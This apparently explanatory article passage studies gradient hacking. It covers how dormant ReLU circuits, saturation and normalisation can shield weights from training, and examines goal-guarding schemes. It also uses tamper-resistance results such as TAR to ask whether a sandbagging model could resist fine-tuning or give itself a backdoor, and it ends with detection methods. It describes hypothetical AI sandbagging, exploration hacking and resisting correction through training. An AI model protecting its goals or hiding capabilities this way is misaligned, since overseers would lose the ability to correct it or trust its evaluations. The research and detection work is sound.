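Leogao objected that weight decay, as a complexity penalty, is "completely broken by batchnorm". If decay shrinks a unit's incoming weights to 5% of their original size, the standard deviation that batch normalisation divides by shrinks by the same factor, so the normalised value does not change. A dormant circuit with batch normalisation after its weights therefore keeps its signal. Decay can still weaken the circuit by shrinking the normalisation layer's scale and shift, and the last set of readout weights.

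Layer normalisation instead rescales all the units in a layer together on each input. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues showed in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* that this lets gradients reach a dead unit if the normalisation comes before the ReLU. Suppose two units have weighted sums of 3 and −4. A simple version of the method divides both by the length of the vector (3, −4), which is 5, to get 0.6 and −0.8. The ReLUs then output 0.6 and 0. If the second sum rises to −3, the length falls to about 4.24 and the first unit's output rises to about 0.71. The second unit still outputs 0, but its weights get a gradient because they affect the first unit's output.

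A dead ReLU unit isn't shielded from gradients if normalisation comes before the ReLU, because its weighted sum still affects the normalised values of other units. Lyle and colleagues expect these gradients to be much smaller than usual, but Adam can enlarge them enough that the unit may become active again. In one experiment, they trained small networks to memorise random labels for images of digits, drawing new labels every 1,000 steps. Networks with normalisation recovered from sudden increases in dead units. If normalisation comes after the ReLU, a dead unit doesn't receive these gradients, because it outputs zero whatever its weighted sum is.

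### Drift and noise

Training also keeps changing the layers around a dormant circuit, which can make a dead unit active on ordinary inputs. It can weaken the earlier unit that supplies x₁, so that the input that used to give x₁ = 12 now gives 9. The pre-activation is then −1, and the trigger no longer works. Later layers change too, so an extra 6 in an intermediate value may affect the output differently. A circuit can therefore lose its function even if none of its own weights change.

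Drift seldom seems to reactivate a silent unit. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) gives a toy model in which an inactive ReLU becomes active again. But in the image classifier that Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tracked, more than 99% of the units that died under Adam never recovered. With plain momentum, about 75% were still dead at the end. The units that recovered under momentum did so mostly when the learning rate dropped, and most of them soon died again. These figures are for ordinary inactive units, so they are weak evidence of how often a trigger survives drift.

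Random variation between batches cannot change a dead unit's weights, but noise added directly to them can. In small networks that classified digits, Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to every weight revived some dead units, and that far fewer dead units accumulated than when they added noise only to the weights of live units. Noise is less likely to activate a circuit that is far from its threshold. If noise moves a bias by about 0.001 per step in random directions, the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a shift of 9 would take about 81 million steps. Much less noise than that could blur a finely graded value stored in the circuit.

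### Training on the trigger

New training data affects a dormant circuit most when it contains the trigger. Suppose a developer trains on the input (12, 0) with a target that the network would hit exactly if the dead unit stayed silent. The unit adds 6, so the error is 6, and the gradients are:

- first incoming weight: 6 × 3 × 1 × 12 = 216
- bias: 6 × 3 × 1 = 18
- readout weight: 6 × 2 = 12

With a learning rate of 0.01, one update changes the first weight from 1 to −1.16 and the bias to −10.18. The pre-activation on the same input falls from 2 to about −24, so the unit is now silent on that input too.

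An input that comes close to the trigger, such as x₁ = 9, still gives a pre-activation of −1 and a gradient of zero, just as x₁ = 0 does. A developer therefore has to find an input that activates the circuit before training can remove it. Nobody can do this for the RSA-2048 example, because nobody knows the factors. Researchers have found that conditional behaviour deliberately trained into language models can survive later training, although this does not show that silent units were responsible.

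Data that differs from the original without containing the trigger may simply silence more units. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier and repeatedly shuffled the labels. They counted a unit as dormant if its average output was zero or very low compared with the rest of its layer. The number of dormant units jumped at each shuffle, but fell over time when the labels stayed fixed. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) examines small language models trained on a changing sequence of languages. Dormant units became more common in the models with 53 million and 106 million parameters, but not in one with 12 million. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer ended up dormant.

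### Deliberate resets

Developers often regard silent units as wasted capacity, and some methods reactivate them. Sokar and colleagues designed one called ReDo for reinforcement learning agents. At regular intervals, it finds dormant units, gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. If it resets only units whose output is always zero, the network's outputs on the data do not change. Their Atari-playing agents scored better with ReDo, usually with a looser threshold that also reset units with low but nonzero outputs.

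In the running example, a reset would erase the dead unit's weights of 1 and −2 and set its outgoing weight to zero, so the unit would add nothing on the input (12, 0). The developer would not need to suspect that a trigger existed. In the RSA-2048 network, ReDo would miss the units that multiply and compare, because they are active on ordinary images. But it would reset the trigger unit, which is enough to disconnect them.

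Similar methods are common in sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break down another model's internal activity into a small number of active units. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained dead units to reconstruct whatever the live units had missed. In one setting, this cut the number of dead units from about 2,700 to 38 out of 9,216. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) found the training example that came closest to activating each dead unit and trained the unit on it. Both methods train dead units for a new function, which would probably overwrite whatever their weights held before.

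A rarely active unit can be mistaken for a dead one, and resetting it based on too little data could remove something useful. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that units for rare features often look dead in a single batch, so it measures activity over 10,000 steps, or between 10 and 50 million tokens.

Dewulf and colleagues looked for dead units in Rnj-1, a language model with 8.3 billion parameters. Its activation function never becomes exactly flat, so they counted a unit as dead if its activity and its share of the updates were both far below normal. About 5,630 of the model's 524,288 feed-forward units counted as dead on each of four datasets of web text, code and mathematics, and 99.7% of the identified units were dead on all four. They concluded that these units contribute little to the network and are not just specialised for some other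 kind of text. That is probably right for most of them, but four ordinary datasets could not reveal a unit that responds only to a rare trigger.

They attribute this to Muon, the optimiser that trained the model. Muon tends to give small updates to units whose gradients have been small for some time, so those units fall further behind. Their replacement, Aurora, makes the updates for all the units in a layer about the same size, and it prevented such deaths in every experiment they ran. Like Adam, Aurora can turn a tiny gradient into a full-sized step, so a nearly silent circuit would lose much of its protection. Rescaling cannot enlarge a gradient of exactly zero, so a completely silent ReLU circuit would still need a reset, a penalty or its own trigger to change it.

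## Whether a network could build such protection for itself

A silent ReLU circuit can go through ordinary training unchanged, but something has to create it first. People arguing about gradient hacking often conflate three questions: whether protective weights exist, whether an optimiser outside the network could find them, and whether a network would acquire them in ordinary training. The saturated AND gate and Abbe and Sandon's construction show that such weights exist for small networks. Pope's meta-learning shows that an outside optimiser can find them, although the weights it found preserved only a constant. These results don't show that ordinary training would produce protective weights, because nobody chooses the weights in ordinary training and the optimiser's objective does not include protection.

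### Content first, then the shield

Gradient descent can build or improve a circuit only while gradients reach it, so it has to finish the circuit before the shield blocks them. Suppose a unit dies at step 1,000 of a million-step run. At best, its incoming weights keep what they had learned by then, while the layers that feed the unit go on changing for another 999,000 steps. If the shield is there from the start, the circuit is whatever the random starting weights happen to form. A circuit that works only if 40 weights have the right signs would appear by chance about once in a trillion tries.

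A unit saturates gradually, and with plain gradient descent it saturates no faster than it recovers. A constant push of 1 needed about 2.2 million steps to bring a sigmoid's bias from 10 down to 0, and the same push needs as many steps to raise it from 0 to 10 because the bias passes through the same slopes. In practice, the push usually fades as the error shrinks, so saturation takes even longer. Adam speeds up both processes, and large initial weights can leave a unit saturated from the start. Otherwise, a deeply saturated unit probably encodes something that the training data reinforced for a long time.

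Gradient descent does not reward shielding, because each update depends on the current loss, and protecting a weight from future updates does not lower that loss. Protection therefore has to arise as a side effect, for example when an oversized update kills a unit or when a gate saturates because sharper answers fit the data better. leogao's objection to learned sigmoids also applies to a shield built out of ordinary units, because the gradient can change any nonlinearity the network has built.

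A circuit could also become protected if the training data changed. It could learn from early examples that contain its trigger, then become inactive when those examples stop. The behavior it learned would still be one that training had once rewarded.

### Deliberate goal-guarding

A network that understood its own training might try to protect itself on purpose. Carlsmith (2023) calls such attempts introspective goal-guarding in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later. One such scheme is Hubinger's example of a network that checks its own objective and fails badly if the objective has changed.

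Carlsmith thinks it would be pretty hard for a network to build such protection for itself, at least if it is not wildly superhuman, though he does not analyse the question in detail. The network would need some access to its own goals and the ability to commit itself to a policy. It would also need a check that responds to tiny changes in the goal, and training might delete that check.

Carlsmith also quotes a version from Holden Karnofsky in which a system compares its policy with a reference policy and does worse the further they diverge. A toy model shows where this is weak. Let q stand for the current goal and r for the stored reference, both starting at 1. Suppose training pushes q down, and the check adds a penalty when the two differ:

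loss = q + 25 × (q − r)²

With a learning rate of 0.01, the first update lowers q to 0.99 and leaves r at 1. Each later update lowers both by 0.005, so after 100 updates q is 0.495 and r is 0.505. Without the check, q would have reached 0 by then. The check only halves the speed of the change, because training moves the reference along with the goal.

If something shielded the reference r, q would settle at 0.98 instead. Training could then make progress only by gradually reducing the penalty strength, the 25 in the formula, which would take about two million updates if that number were trainable. So the scheme could work well only if the network already had a way to shield the reference.

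Carlsmith suggests treating gradient hacking as a capability that researchers can train for and test. One obstacle is that a model may have no access to its own weights. Researchers could remove this obstacle by giving the model its own weights, or another model's, and asking it to edit them so that a certain kind of training has a chosen result. They would start with a version of the task that the model can manage. He also proposes a contest in which one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another tries to remove it, perhaps without training on the inputs that trigger it.

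### The argument from tamper resistance

A post from March 2026, *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, examines the problem using experiments that researchers had already done for another purpose. It considers a developer who wants to measure a model's dangerous capabilities before deciding whether to deploy it. Because the model might sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability, the developer first trains it on questions with correct answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then tests it on new questions of the same kind.

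Carlsmith expects fine-tuning to make a model show its capabilities in most cases. When people know the right answer, gradient descent penalises a wrong one whatever the motive behind it, unless the model can resist the gradients. The post discusses whether a model of roughly human-level ability could resist them, and so keep failing to show its capabilities even after fine-tuning.

No one has observed a model doing this, so the post argues from tamper resistance, the study of how to make models hard to modify. Tamper-resistance researchers control the weights, the data and the optimiser. The post assumes that a gradient hacker can affect only the model's activations and outputs, which the researchers can also control. It argues that if the researchers can't find weights that resist fine-tuning, a gradient hacker should also find it hard to do so.

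### How TAR searches for resistant weights

The post's main example is Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They wanted to release a language model that lacked certain hazardous knowledge and would not regain it through fine-tuning. They first applied an ordinary safeguard, which scrambled the model's internal representations of the restricted material. Then they repeated the following cycle 750 times:

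1. Simulate attacks by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps.
2. Measure how well the safeguard has survived in the attacked weights.
3. Compute the gradient of that measure at the attacked weights, and use it to update the original weights.
4. In the same update, include a second loss that preserves the model's other abilities.

TAR uses meta-learning, as Pope's experiment does, but does not backpropagate through the inner training run. It treats the change an attack makes to the weights as a constant, so it applies the gradient at the attacked weights directly to the original weights.

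When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for a high attacker loss, it learned to make that loss very high for the first few steps, but the loss stayed low later in the attack. When they rewarded uncertain predictions instead, the model eventually blocked the attacker throughout the 64 steps.

The tests used an 8-billion-parameter model and multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Guessing would score 25%. The column for results after attacks shows the average over up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, which run for 500 steps by default.

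| Subject | Undefended | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Fall in general accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

With four other safeguards, biosecurity scores rose back to 61–66% after the same attacks. TAR was less reliable against attacks that trained only a few parameters or used some learning rates that its simulated attacks had not included.

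### How long the resistance lasts

An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, and a later version claims hundreds. Between the two versions, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, and found that both could fail when the attacker changed only the random seed. Using a different implementation of the training code or slightly different settings could also make the defences much less effective. According to *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo TAR's protection.

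TAR also seems to hide knowledge more than it removes it. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that protected models could still reveal harmful knowledge without any fine-tuning.

Newer defences have the same trouble with longer training. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen defences and tested six, not including TAR. They applied each of the six to four models, then fine-tuned the defended models on harmful examples for three passes through the data at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it had been at release. For one model at the highest learning rate, all six defended versions ended with harmfulness scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's. The clearest exception was the defence VAA, which kept one model's harmfulness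 low throughout. In several other runs, harmfulness rose only as the model lost general ability.

Their explanation is that each defence is designed against a limited attacker, such as one who trains for a fixed number of steps, and nothing enforces the protection after release. A defended model might start where the loss is nearly flat and updates are small, then reach a steeper part if training continues. This would be partial shielding, but Zloczower and colleagues say it is only one possible mechanism and note that TAR does not necessarily flatten the attacker's loss. The failure of these defences is therefore evidence about resistance to fine-tuning in general, and only indirectly about gradient shielding.

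Interventions during pretraining last longer. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical text from a model's training data and added training steps that raised its loss on medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone. According to the March post, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered pretraining data, produced resistance that lasted much longer than TAR's. But these methods mainly stop a model from acquiring knowledge, while a sandbagging model has to keep the knowledge and stop training from bringing it out.

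*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) comes closer to that case. In it, researchers trained a model to sandbag selectively on finding vulnerabilities in code, then used TAR to make the sandbagging harder to remove. On average, the model resisted attempts to elicit its ability better than all the comparison models did. But the fine-tuning tests ran for only 64, 16 and 2 steps, so it is unclear whether the resistance would outlast the few hundred steps that undo TAR elsewhere.

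### What TAR's failure implies

According to the March post, TAR may have failed either because no weights resist fine-tuning in the required way or because such weights exist and TAR can't find them. The post describes a proof that no such weights exist as unlikely. A failed search is also weak evidence that they don't exist, because a search starting from an ordinary language model would be very unlikely to arrive at anything like Abbe and Sandon's gates.

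The comparison between researcher and gradient hacker is also imperfect because TAR has to resist many kinds of attack, whereas a sandbagging model might need to survive only one kind of fine-tuning. The model's advantage shrinks if the developer tries several learning rates and data orders, as Qi and colleagues did. The post also assumes that the model is not hugely more intelligent than the researchers, who have meta-learning as an extra tool.

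It has three other caveats. Tamper-resistance methods usually start from a finished model, but a network might develop its own goals earlier in training, when training can reach different weights. Better methods may also succeed where TAR failed. The argument covers only supervised fine-tuning, not the many other ways of training modern models.

Commenters disagreed about how far the conclusion extends. One gave another reason to expect gradient hacking to be hard, based on a conjecture that gradient descent approximates Bayesian learning, where suitable evidence can reverse any earlier change of belief. A model can't choose the evidence in a fixed dataset. The commenter acknowledged that this was far from a proof. A second commenter objected that training with momentum behaves more like a system that loses energy through friction and settles into a state it can't easily leave.

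Reinforcement learning came up in the same discussion as a possible way around the argument. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying actions that would earn a high reward, so training never reinforces them. Fine-tuning on written answers counters this. One commenter suggested that a model could instead use reinforcement learning to give itself a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on a trigger and that later fine-tuning could not remove unless the developer knew the trigger. But someone who had tried to elicit exploration hacking replied that the attempt had not worked very well.

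Another comment explained why even the narrow case matters. A safety case for using one AI system to monitor another relied on supervised fine-tuning to put an upper limit on how well a model could recognise its own outputs, but the argument had a "missing piece" because it had not ruled out gradient hacking.

### What a developer could detect

Most of these mechanisms would leave traces that a developer could record during training:

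| Mechanism | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Dead unit | An output of zero on every example |
| Saturated gate | Outputs near 0 or 1, with tiny gradients for the incoming weights |
| Active part of a dormant circuit | Outputs that vary, but weights with gradients of exactly zero |
| Large weight protected by clipping | A weight far larger than the updates, with clipping at nearly every step |
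| Updates lost to rounding | A nonzero gradient, but a stored weight that stays the same |
| Stop-gradient | A computed slope of zero where the measured slope is not zero |

Such traces can also have harmless causes, such as tokens that never appear in the training text. A developer can use the records to find which parameters are not learning, but would need a separate investigation to find out what those parameters do.

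The most obvious sign can also be misleading, like the huge weights in Pope's network. To find the real cause, leogao recommended first checking whether the output after any ReLU was all zeros. If none was, the next step would be to examine the size of the gradient and the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss.

Where the gradient is zero, a Hessian with only positive eigenvalues indicates a local minimum, and one with both positive and negative eigenvalues indicates a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions. A zero eigenvalue indicates a direction with no curvature. A dead unit's parameters have rows of zeros in the Hessian, because small changes to them affect neither the loss nor any other parameter's gradient. But zero eigenvalues are common in healthy networks too, since every active ReLU unit can provide a flat direction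 in which changes to its incoming and readout weights offset each other. Computing the whole Hessian is practical only for small networks, so developers of large models would have to estimate parts of it.

Millidge is fairly optimistic about detection because developers know in advance where an architecture has stop-gradients or steps without a useful gradient. They can also record which gradients get clipped, and he regards constant clipping of the same parameters as a possible warning sign. Developers could use curvature estimates to find the very flat or badly conditioned regions where a gradient hacker might persist. He makes an exception for cancellation across a batch, which is not tied to any visible feature of the architecture.

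Cancellation would not show up in ordinary logs because the software averages the gradients before recording them. Equal numbers of gradients of 1 and −1 average to 0, as a dead unit's gradients do. But their squares average to 1, so a log of gradients from individual examples would distinguish cancellation from a dead unit. For a batch of 1,000 examples, a full log would be 1,000 times as large as the averaged gradient. Adam's running average of squared gradients offers a check that needs less storage, since the gradients in a random batch seldom cancel exactly.

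Even a complete log might not be enough to identify a gradient hacker, because strong cancellation is common in ordinary training. A more direct test would be to change the targets on the examples where a suspected behaviour occurs.
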